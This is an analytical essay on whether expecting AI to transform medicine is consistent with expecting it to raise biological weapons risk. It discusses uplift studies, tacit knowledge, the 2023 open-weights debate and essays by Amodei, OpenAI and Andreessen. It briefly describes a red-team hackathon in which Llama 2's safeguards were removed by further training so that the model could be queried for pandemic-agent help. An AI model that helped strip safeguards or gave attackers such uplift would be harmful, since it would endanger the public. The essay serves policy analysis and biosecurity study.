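# Are beliefs about AI's benefits for medicine and its biological weapons risk consistent?

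## The two beliefs, and what it takes for them to conflict

Two predictions about AI and biology are common. The first is that AI will greatly speed up medicine by helping researchers find drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests faster, so that patients get treatments that would otherwise have come decades later or never. The second is that AI will greatly help people cause biological harm, either by enabling people to do dangerous laboratory work they could not have done before or by making skilled groups more capable. Some people believe both predictions and some believe neither, but many believe one and doubt the other, and their opponents tend to accuse them of inconsistency. These opponents argue that an AI good enough at biology to cure cancer would surely be of some use to a terrorist, so anyone who thinks AI would be useless to terrorists has little reason to expect cures from it.

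The complaint has some basis, because the two predictions depend on overlapping abilities. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pairs the hope of faster drug discovery and better vaccines with a worry about misuse, and traces both to the same underlying skills, such as reasoning over biological data. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) opens with GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery, then turns to what else such a model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, also pairs the benefits with the risk, but cautions that nobody knows how much AI raises the overall level of biological risk.

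The overlap is only partial, though. Whether the two beliefs conflict depends on what a person means by "help", who gets the help, which kind of AI provides it, and what the recipient would have done without it. Most of the disagreements are about one of these points, so the definitions come first.

### The terms

Knowledge or a tool is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Most of biology is dual use. For example, a technique for growing cells works the same whoever uses it. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an AI capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through what someone intends and does. Dual use is the reason to suspect that the two beliefs are either both true or both false. It is a weak reason, because the term doesn't specify how much benefit or harm is possible. It covers both kitchen knives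 and uranium centrifuges, which no one regulates alike.

A language model is a general AI system, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in words and code. A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, coined the term "biological design tool" and argued that the two kinds of AI pose different risks. On this account, language models mainly widen access to existing abilities, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling on what a sophisticated group could do. The benefits plausibly divide in the same way. A language model might let a small clinic's laboratory do what only a university hospital could do before, while a design tool might find a molecule that no chemist would have thought of.

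The line between language models and narrow biology tools has blurred since 2023. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. Language models have also begun to do design work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) lists proteins that Claude designed autonomously and that worked in laboratory tests.

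Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that can recite a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook and can find the right page. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how well the two groups do the same task.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way, as the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied the word to bad actors doing real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one. In AI safety circles the word has come to suggest weapons, which obscures its broader meaning. According to the glossary, the underlying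 question is whether access to AI makes people more capable in a given field, and productivity researchers ask the same question about office workers. Uplift to a cancer laboratory and uplift to a terrorist are the same kind of quantity, though they may differ greatly in size.

The two beliefs also share much of their evidence. A study of real weapons work could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers mostly study harmless substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria. Read literally, many of the results people cite about bioweapons are therefore about how much AI helps with ordinary biology.

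The two beliefs can also be about different users. Novice uplift is help for people with little training in biology, and expert uplift is help for people who already have that training. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported a warning about novice uplift. OpenAI expected that its models, without safeguards, would soon let people with no background in biology do potentially dangerous things, mostly by repeating what experts already know how to do. Drug companies are mainly interested in expert uplift. So a person who thinks AI helps trained scientists a lot and beginners only a little can be hopeful about medicine and calm about lone amateurs, but would still have to address the risk from malicious experts.

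The last two terms concern things AI might not change. A lab bottleneck is a limit on biological work set by hands-on skill, equipment, materials or waiting time, not by information. For example, better advice does not make cells divide faster. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into written instructions, and it makes up a large part of hands-on skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching somebody else and then failing many times under supervision. Written instructions may tell a student to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the instrument and the room, and people learn to judge that through practice.

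People disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that the picture was slightly exaggerated for most routine work. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Sandbrink's older paper distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is the muscle memory of using an instrument such as a pipette, which a chatbot probably won't help with. "Weak" knowledge covers the small adjustments that nobody bothered to write down but anybody could. "Communal" knowledge is spread among people in different specialities. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to be able to lower the weak and communal barriers, so the claim that AI cannot teach tacit knowledge may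 be false for much of it.

### The exchange of 2023

The clearest statement of the consistency question came in an argument about open models in the autumn of 2023. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it run, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards with a little further training. In October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, released a preprint on this danger, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). They had run a hackathon in which participants assigned openly malicious goals questioned Meta's Llama 2 model, with and without its safeguards. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, though the hackathon had no comparison group using only a search engine.

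Colleagues also noticed that the paper lacked a control group. In *Public Weights?*, a personal post, SecureBio employee jefftk (2023) found the paper undecided between two messages. The first, which it showed well, was that publishing a model's weights lets others remove the safeguards. The second, which it could not show without a control group, was that current models already help people get the key information. jefftk guessed that a group without the model would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the probability of that at 17%.

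In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI researchers shared the essay on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. 1a3orn set two tests for the claim that open models contribute to bioterrorism. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, also known as uplift. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people. If lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, a language model can remove only that 0.1%.

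1a3orn found no good evidence for either. The best evidence was a set of statements from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest was a single experiment without a control group. The essay then argued that if open AI models sped up the cure for several forms of cancer, that benefit could outweigh even a hundred repeats of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people.

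One of the SecureBio paper's authors, speaking only for themselves, conceded in the comments that a search-engine control would have made the paper much more rigorous, and that without one it did not show that current open models add significantly to the risk from non-experts. The author still stood by the claim about future models, arguing that language models matter less as stores of information than as cheap experts on call, something like the senior student whom a newcomer to a laboratory asks for help. The author then asked whether people who were confident that language models won't help with bioweapons would also bet on roughly zero impact on pharmaceutical research, or on biology in general, over the next three to ten years. If not, what did they think was conceptually different about weapons?

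The co-author also objected that 1a3orn forecast AI's benefits but not its risks. The cancer cures 1a3orn counted would have to come from future AI, since no open model in 2023 could do much about cancer, but the attacks 1a3orn counted were limited to what AI could do at the time.

1a3orn granted that the complaint about dates made sense. 1a3orn's answer to the bet was roughly that models built specifically for biotechnology were much more likely than language models to matter to biotechnology research. Language models might well speed up laboratory work, but in a generic way, as Excel does. 1a3orn thought that if all laboratory work, including terrorists', went 40% faster, that would probably be good for the world on the whole. 1a3orn mostly did not expect big breakthroughs to come from language models.

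This reply is consistent because its prediction is the same for pharmaceutical research and weapons work: language models will help each somewhat, by the same mechanism and in the same proportion. The conclusion that the result is good on balance comes from a belief about people, that far more of the world's laboratory work is benign than malign. The large hopes for medicine are based on another kind of AI.

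Reconciling the two beliefs this way weakens 1a3orn's argument in two places. If language models bring few breakthroughs, cancer cures are no longer a reason to keep open language models legal, which was the policy in dispute. And if the hopes rest on specialised biological models, somebody can pose the same bet about those, which Sandbrink expected to raise the ceiling of harm. Neither point shows that 1a3orn's position is incoherent, but the argument would have had to address both. The position could also be consistent and wrong, since "few breakthroughs from language models" was a forecast from the days of GPT-4, and a language model that designs working proteins counts against it.

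### Four things that people call inconsistency

The co-author's bet, the complaint about dates and jefftk's remark about two messages are different charges, though in a heated thread people express them all as "you can't have it both ways". People use "inconsistency" to mean four different faults, and a person can commit one without committing the others.

Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true, which is the plainest kind of conflict. "Language models cannot teach anybody practical laboratory skills" contradicts "language models will train the next generation of laboratory technicians". The two headline beliefs do not contradict each other in any combination, because one is about patients, the other is about attacks, and logic alone does not connect them. People usually contradict themselves by defending a narrow claim about weapons with a sweeping claim about AI.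 A popular example is "It only repeats what is already on the internet". If that is true, it is true of drug research as well, so someone raising money for an AI drug company would contradict themselves by saying it.

Incoherent probabilities are a subtler fault. If one claim implies another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. Take three claims about the year 2035:

- M: language models let small companies with few specialists carry out laboratory programmes that today need large expert teams.
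- C: language models can guide people through difficult laboratory work.
- H: somebody uses such guidance to cause an epidemic.

M implies C, so a person who gives M 60% and C 20% has made a mistake, whatever the facts turn out to be. It is the kind of mistake that the co-author's bet could bring to light. But suppose that the same person gives M 60%, C 60% and H 1%. Is that incoherent? It is not. H implies C and needs much more besides: somebody who wants an epidemic, the materials, the luck, and nobody stepping in. Written out,

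P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C),

so 1% = 60% × P(H given C), and the last term comes to about 1.7%. The person's numbers for medicine and for harm are compatible, but they commit the person to a third number, the chance that guidance of this quality, once it exists, leads to an epidemic. It is fair to ask where the 1.7% comes from. The same sum constrains people at the other end. Somebody who puts H at 10% must put C at 10% or more, and if that person also expects next to nothing for medicine, the pessimism has to come from whatever stands between a capable laboratory and a cured patient.

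An unequal standard means accepting a kind of evidence or argument about benefits while rejecting the same kind about risks, or the reverse, without a stated reason. The complaint about dates was that 1a3orn looked at the future for one purpose and at the present for another, which is a charge of using an unequal standard rather than of holding incompatible beliefs. Similarly, someone might take a high score on a biology exam as proof that AI will transform medicine but call the same score meaningless in a discussion of weapons. Someone else might dismiss a company's claims about its drug pipeline as marketing but believe its unpublished findings about danger. Uplift studies use harmless stand-in tasks, so anyone who cites a disappointing trial as proof that AI is no use to terrorists should also count it as some evidence that AI is not much use to a junior technician.

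The words "without a stated reason" matter because a person may think precautions against a rare catastrophe are worth taking on weaker evidence than approving a drug would require. That is a policy about when to act, and the person can still weigh all the evidence by one standard when deciding what to believe. The standard becomes unequal when they start to report the weak evidence as strong. People can hold an unequal standard for different reasons. Sometimes it is an oversight, as 1a3orn's quick concession suggests it was in that case. This report calls it motivated asymmetry when it comes from what the person wants to be true or has an interest in. Showing that requires evidence about the person as well as a flaw in the argument.

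Finally, the conflict can be between people in the same camp. "AI optimists say that it will cure everything and then that it can't help with weapons" may describe AI optimists as a group without describing any one of them. There were many such disagreements on both sides in the 2023 discussion. Under the LessWrong posting of *Propaganda or Science*, another supporter of open models called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument, because AI is increasingly useful for most things and weapons are unlikely to be an exception. But this reader added that electric light and paper are useful to weapons makers too, and nobody would ban paper. Better evidence, in this reader's view, would be a sign that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with things in general. Someone replied that the comparison should be between attack and defence. On the other side, one commenter insisted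 that nobody serious thought current models added much risk, and another gave an example of somebody who seemed to think so. An outsider who reads such a thread as a single position will find contradictions throughout, but finding out whether a person is inconsistent requires asking that person both questions.

### Two models

Much of the remaining disagreement is about arithmetic, and two toy calculations show how. The figures in both are invented for illustration.

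The first is about time saved. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to get from idea to pharmacy, with 4 years of discovery followed by 8 years of everything else. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would still be 8 years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When only part of a job gets faster, the time taken by the rest limits the overall speedup.

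Two people can agree on every fact in this example and still judge it differently. One sees a revolution because a tenfold gain in discovery is enormous, while the other sees that a patient waits more than eight years. The model measures only time, not how many drugs are produced or how good they are. An AI that picked better candidates, so that fewer failed later, could change medicine a great deal without making any single drug arrive sooner.

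The second model estimates the chance that a generic laboratory project, good or bad, succeeds. The project has five independent steps that must all work, two that depend on knowledge and three that depend on hands-on skill. If each step has a 0.5 chance of working, the project succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance to 0.9 for each knowledge step and does nothing for the other three, the project's chance of success rises to 0.9² × 0.5³, or 10.1%.

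Next, give the same AI to somebody with clumsier hands, whose three hands-on steps work one time in ten.

| | Hands-on steps at 0.5 | Hands-on steps at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 3.1% | 0.025% |
| Success with AI | 10.1% | 0.081% |
| Relative uplift | 3.24 times | 3.24 times |
| Absolute uplift | 7.0 percentage points | 0.056 percentage points |

Relative uplift is the ratio of the success rates with and without AI, and absolute uplift is the difference between them in percentage points. The ratio is the same in both columns because the hands-on steps cancel out, leaving only (0.9 ÷ 0.5)², or 3.24. The difference still depends on those steps, so in a thousand attempts, AI adds about 70 successes for the first group and about half of one for the second.

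So two people can agree that AI more than triples the chance of success and disagree completely about the danger, because they have different users in mind. Somebody could also expect the same tool, with the same relative effect, to do a lot for medicine and little for terrorism, if the first column describes a practised research team and the second a lone amateur. The headline "AI makes novices three times as likely to succeed" is compatible with either column, so judging the danger also requires knowing the starting rate.

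*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same reasoning to real assessments. The chance of overall success can be no higher than the chance of passing the most restrictive stage, so as long as that stage is physical, large gains at the informational stages may make little difference in practice. In the table, even perfect knowledge would raise the clumsy group's chance of success only to 0.1%, which is its chance of completing all three hands-on steps.

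But in the same model, the chance of success rises much more if AI also helps a little with the hands-on steps. If AI raises each of the three from 0.1 to 0.2, along with the gain in knowledge, success rises to 0.65%. That is about 26 times the starting rate, compared with 3.24 times from knowledge alone, because small improvements at several steps multiply. This is a good part of why people argue so hard over tacit knowledge, and why it matters that, on Chan and colleagues' reading, trials have so far found AI more helpful with digital tasks than with physical ones. The model also leaves out a good deal. Laboratories repeat failed steps, and steps are seldom independent, since a person who is bad at one is likely to be bad at the next.

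Danger depends on absolute uplift, but also on how many people try and how much damage a success does. A group that starts from a high level may gain little in relative terms, but Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement for states and similarly equipped groups could still have greater absolute significance.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows what happens when somebody fills in all the blanks. The report considers a future AI that coaches people in laboratory work and in planning, and guesses what share of three groups could make a virus in a laboratory setting without it and with it:

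| Group | Rough size | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 times | 20 points |
| People with a science or engineering bachelor's degree | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 times | 10 points |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 points |

The biologists have the largest absolute uplift but the smallest relative one. Because their group is small, they account for only about 30,000 newly capable people, compared with 2 million people with bachelor's degrees and 1.8 million others. Righetti estimates that well under one in a million people in any group would want to try in a given year. Together, these estimates imply that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

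That increase is roughly sevenfold but less than one percentage point, so two readers could accept the same estimates and still describe them differently, one saying that AI barely changes the odds and the other that it makes things seven times worse. Righetti estimates that it amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave similar medians, somewhat lower in places. Everyone's ranges were very wide, and Righetti's own runs from 0.15% to 13% for the world with the AI.

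### The four combinations

With each effect either large or small there are four positions, and none of them is inconsistent by itself.

A person who expects AI to have large effects on both medicine and biological weapons risk thinks that the AI abilities relevant to both will in practice help patients and attackers alike. OpenAI says something close to this in public.

Someone who expects AI to greatly benefit medicine but cause little harm has to assume that something holds back attackers but not drug companies. Attackers might lack hands-on skill, few people might want to carry out an attack, or safeguards might work. In terms of the probabilities above, P(H given C) has to be low.

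Someone who expects AI to help medicine only a little but to greatly increase the risk from biological weapons must believe that new treatments face an obstacle that attackers don't. The obvious candidate is the 8 years that AI doesn't shorten in the first model, if they consist of trials and approvals, which attackers would skip.

A person who expects AI to have little effect on either medicine or biological weapons risk probably thinks that lab work is the bottleneck for everyone, or that AI will be just another useful piece of office software, as 1a3orn thought of language models in 2023.

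## The view that both the benefits and the dangers are large

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest public case for expecting both large benefits and large dangers from AI. He started out as a biologist, and his company now sells the technology whose effects he predicts. His long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what AI could do for medicine and much else, and a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), describes what could go wrong.

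Both essays assume the same future system, which Amodei calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do.

### The case for medicine

Economists ask how much extra output a business gets from one more worker or machine. The answer depends on what else is scarce, since an air force without planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei wants people to consider the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

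Amodei names four limits on what intelligence alone can do in biology. Good data are scarce, because most measurements are noisy and few isolate a single cause. Experiments are slow, taking days or weeks on cells, months on animals, and years on people. The body is so complex that it is hard to change one part of it predictably. Finally, there are human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials. He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

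Many biologists cite the same limits as a reason to expect little from AI. They see it as a way to analyse data that somebody else has to produce. Amodei considers this the most common misunderstanding of his view. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including choosing experiments, inventing methods, and getting the practical work done by controlling laboratory robots or directing people, as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

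He bases his estimate of the speedup on the history of biology. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and most of these are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

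This evidence is only suggestive. Hindsight makes a missed connection look easier to see than it was. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better students for the next, so repeated success doesn't show that talent was the limiting factor.

Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a discovery needs eight rounds of experiments, done one after another, and each takes three months, the work takes two years. A better planner might need only four rounds, but even a million planners could not finish in a week. They could pursue other discoveries at the same time, however, so Amodei is open even to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10.

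He expects that by the end of that period medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and prevent Alzheimer's. He adds that some rare cancers may persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse.

Some readers found this too cautious. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will reach the level of the best humans and then stay near it for 5 to 10 years. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, saying that AI will probably go on to build better AI, but that the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other factors become the main limits.

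### The case for danger

In the second essay, Amodei starts from the idea that killing on a huge scale takes both ability and motive, which he thinks seldom occur together. Somebody able to cause an epidemic today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The people who commit massacres mostly have none of these.

Amodei fears that an AI able to coach anybody to a virologist's level would break the link between having the skill to make biological weapons and having the restraint not to. That link already has exceptions. Amodei names Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had a trained virologist, though its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

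As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic and one in 10,000 is able to. If the desire and the ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.03. If AI made one person in 100 able to cause an epidemic, that number would rise to 3. If skilled people are less likely than others to want to cause one, as Amodei believes, the number before AI would be below 0.03 and the increase would be steeper.

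However, there is evidence that terrorists tend to be relatively well educated. Amodei replies that this is what we would see if attacks were difficult, because only capable people would succeed at them. He predicts that once an attack needs little skill, less capable people will start to carry it out, as they do with school shootings. His reply is logically sound, but it also means that the record of past terrorism can't show whether people with the skill to attack are less likely to want to. The argument therefore relies on a plausible assumption about who becomes a virologist.

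Amodei thinks most sceptics underrate how fast AI is improving. In 2023 they said that everything a model could provide was already on Google. He says this was never true of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year models were outperforming Google on some steps. The sceptics then said that models could supply theory but could not help anyone through the whole process. In response, Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He thinks models without safeguards are now probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, from beginning to end.

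Amodei's "doubling or tripling" is relative uplift. He gives no starting rate, so the absolute gain could be large or tiny. Righetti guessed at a much steeper rise for people with technical degrees, but that guess was about a future AI.

Another objection is that society can block biological weapons in other ways, notably by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Amodei supports this requirement, but the United States did not have one when he wrote, and he sees it as an addition to safeguards on AI.

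He says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that few people would use the ability if they had it. Violent loners are erratic. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a chosen victim, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many such people have. It would also take months of patient work, even with an AI explaining every step. He adds in a footnote that mass murder seems to follow fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

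In the notation of the previous section, this is an argument that P(H given C) is low. Amodei considers it flimsy protection because fashions change, ideological terrorists can be very patient, and the motive only has to arise once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years. He doesn't estimate the probability, and someone could accept all his reasoning and still put it at 1% or 30%.

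### The essays side by side

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, judged the second essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work. The two essays do agree on the main mechanism, in which an AI without a body gets practical biology done by telling people what to do. Anyone who accepts this for medicine has a reason to take it seriously for weapons, and vice versa.

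The people who receive the instructions are different, though. In the first essay they resemble graduate students, with laboratory training, a working lab and colleagues nearby. In the second they resemble a customer being guided by technical support over the phone for weeks or months. Coaching the second kind of person is much harder, and success with the first kind is little evidence that AI could do it. The first essay could be entirely right about medicine even if AI never taught a beginner to do laboratory work.

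Amodei spends pages on physical limits in the first essay, but in the second he focuses mostly on knowledge, skill and motive, and mentions that materials have become easier to get. Some of this difference is justified. His limits on medicine mostly concern discovering something new about the human body and then showing that it is safe. An attacker who copies what experts already know has less need of new data, and no attacker waits for a regulator's approval. But secrecy and the police are also human constraints, and Amodei gives them little space even though they affect attackers far more than drug companies.

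Growing cells and repeating failed experiments take time for everybody. In the second essay, Amodei treats this slowness as something that might deter an attacker, because most disturbed people lack the patience for it. He gives much less attention to the possibility that an attacker persists for months and still fails.

Hands-on skill is the larger gap in both essays. The first essay's list of limits leaves out tacit knowledge. Amodei is consistent on this point, since he treats manual skill in both cases as something AI can coach people through. But the omission matters little for medicine, where the people doing the work already have the skill, while it considerably weakens his argument about loners, which depends entirely on that skill.

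The two essays also make claims about different levels of AI. Amodei expects the cures 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, but the danger he discusses most comes earlier, from models like those of 2025 and 2026. These timelines are consistent, because teaching a person what thousands of experts already know should take less intelligence than discovering what none of them knows. Amodei also expects dangers that depend on a real discovery to need more advanced AI, as cures do. He says that creating a new kind of organism that scientists warned about in 2024 would take AI far more capable than today's.

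The difference in levels also shows which benefit to compare with the danger. If today's models can nearly guide an engineer through a long and difficult biological project, they should also be helping small companies and provincial hospitals do laboratory work that used to need specialists. That benefit, rather than a cure for cancer, should be appearing at about the same time as the danger. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask Amodei for examples of beginners who can now do such work, but asking him where the cures are makes the wrong comparison.

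Vaccines are the hardest part to reconcile. In the first essay, Amodei uses the Covid vaccines, approved in nine months, to show how fast medicine can move when a product works well, and he looks forward to vaccines for almost anything. In the second, he expects little from defence, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. He repeated this in a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open models, where he said defence would take several years even in the best case and gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme behind the Covid vaccines, as the example.

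Both readings of the episode can be true. Nine months is very fast for developing a drug but very slow compared with the spread of an epidemic, and approving a vaccine is not the same as giving it to billions of people. But the medical advances hoped for in the first essay would, if they happened, reduce the danger described in the second. Amodei's view therefore implies a dangerous period of years in which AI can already guide an attacker but has not yet transformed medicine. The size of the risk depends heavily on how long that period lasts.

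### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's timeline for medicine has hardly changed. In October 2024 he thought the whole list of cures might arrive in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or between 2031 and 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same range.

Amodei's wording has been less consistent. In a video for investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. That prediction leaves out the stubborn cancers and irreversible damage mentioned in the original essay. Later that month, he said that there were only "early results" so far and that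 experiments and trials would still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

Amodei had already conceded more than that in August, when he wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He added that most people now found talk of curing cancer deceptive, and that what would work was "actually curing cancer". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Anthropic was then weeks from a share sale at a price that depended almost entirely on future results. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Amodei's worries, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei keeps asserting AI's great potential without arguing for it. The complaint is fair for the later essays,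 which mostly refer back to the first.

The danger has not materialised either. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models might already have the knowledge needed for a biological attack. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described the risks to computer security as real and present and said that biological ones "may soon follow". Judged by the same standard, neither the lack of cures nor the lack of attacks refutes him, since he expects cures to take years and attacks to be rare. But events so far have not confirmed either half of his view.

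In the June essay, Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of an AI model that fails safety tests, including tests for biological weapons. For drugs, he worries more about regulators being too slow and asks them to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. This difference is not an unequal standard in the sense used here, though it looks like one, because it rests on a claim about the two fields that evidence could overturn. He says that AI brings new dangers quickly and nobody has experience with them, whereas drug regulators built their system, which typically takes 7 to 8 years, for candidates that usually fail. One can doubt that AI-designed drugs will fail less often.

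Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. So when he calls the danger large, he is mainly describing what unprotected models could do. Someone who expects no attack because the safeguards will hold may disagree with him only about how much work the safeguards need.

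### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also holds both beliefs but expects the medical benefits to come in a somewhat different way. In *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), the company blames slow progress partly on specialisation. It says that biomedicine has split into more than 20 fields whose members can barely follow one another's work, and that AI can translate between them. About 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, roughly three quarters of them to find and compare published research. These uses are more modest than a virtual biologist running the laboratory, though OpenAI also describes robotic laboratories that shorten a cycle of experiments from months to days.

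OpenAI calls clinical trials the real bottleneck and cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten them by more than 20%. It gives a figure of 8.3 years for a typical new drug, so a 20% cut would save about 1.7 years. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the century of progress in a decade that Amodei forecasts. However, the estimate is for particular tools, while Amodei's forecast is for an AI that doesn't yet exist.

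The translation argument also implies a danger, which OpenAI's optimism makes hard to dismiss. If AI combines expertise from different specialities for a drug company, it could do the same for a small group with bad intentions, which would lower the "communal" barrier that Sandbrink described.

OpenAI's public position on the danger is close to Amodei's. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes a 2025 statement in which the company said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. A company representative told Axios that the safeguards needed "near perfection".

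Google DeepMind has worked on medicine largely through biological design tools. Its AlphaFold system predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs uses such models to design drugs. Amodei admires AlphaFold but treats it as a proof of principle from a narrow tool. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, set separate warning levels for models that could help non-experts develop known biological threats and models that could help experts develop new ones. Amodei's argument about skill and motive mainly concerns help for non-experts.

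OpenAI and Amodei disagree most clearly over defence. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI aims to give trusted institutions advanced AI early enough that society's resilience grows faster than the risk. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company pays for access to its biology model for groups working on early detection, screening and medical countermeasures. Amodei supports the same kinds of work but expects less from them, and for now relies mainly on preventing misuse of the model itself. His reason is that a response to an epidemic has to reach huge numbers of people before the disease does. Better detection would provide some of that time, but even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to manufacture it and give the injections.

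## The view that the benefits are large and the dangers small

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) expects even more from AI than Amodei does, from curing all diseases to travelling between the stars. He calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. He discusses five risks and dismisses four, including mass unemployment and machines that kill everybody, but he accepts the fifth, that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find AI useful.

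Andreessen barely mentions biological weapons in the essay, and points out that making one is already a crime. He wants governments to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He wants no regulatory barriers for open models because, he argues, AI is just "math and code" and only a totalitarian state could hold it back.

This is an argument that restrictions would fail, not that the danger is small. If AI will be everywhere, like air, attackers will have it too. Amodei thinks a developer's safeguards can make the risk very small, but a supporter of open models can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. Someone who wants open models and expects little harm has to believe that even an unprotected model would add little to what attackers can do, or that defences will stop them.

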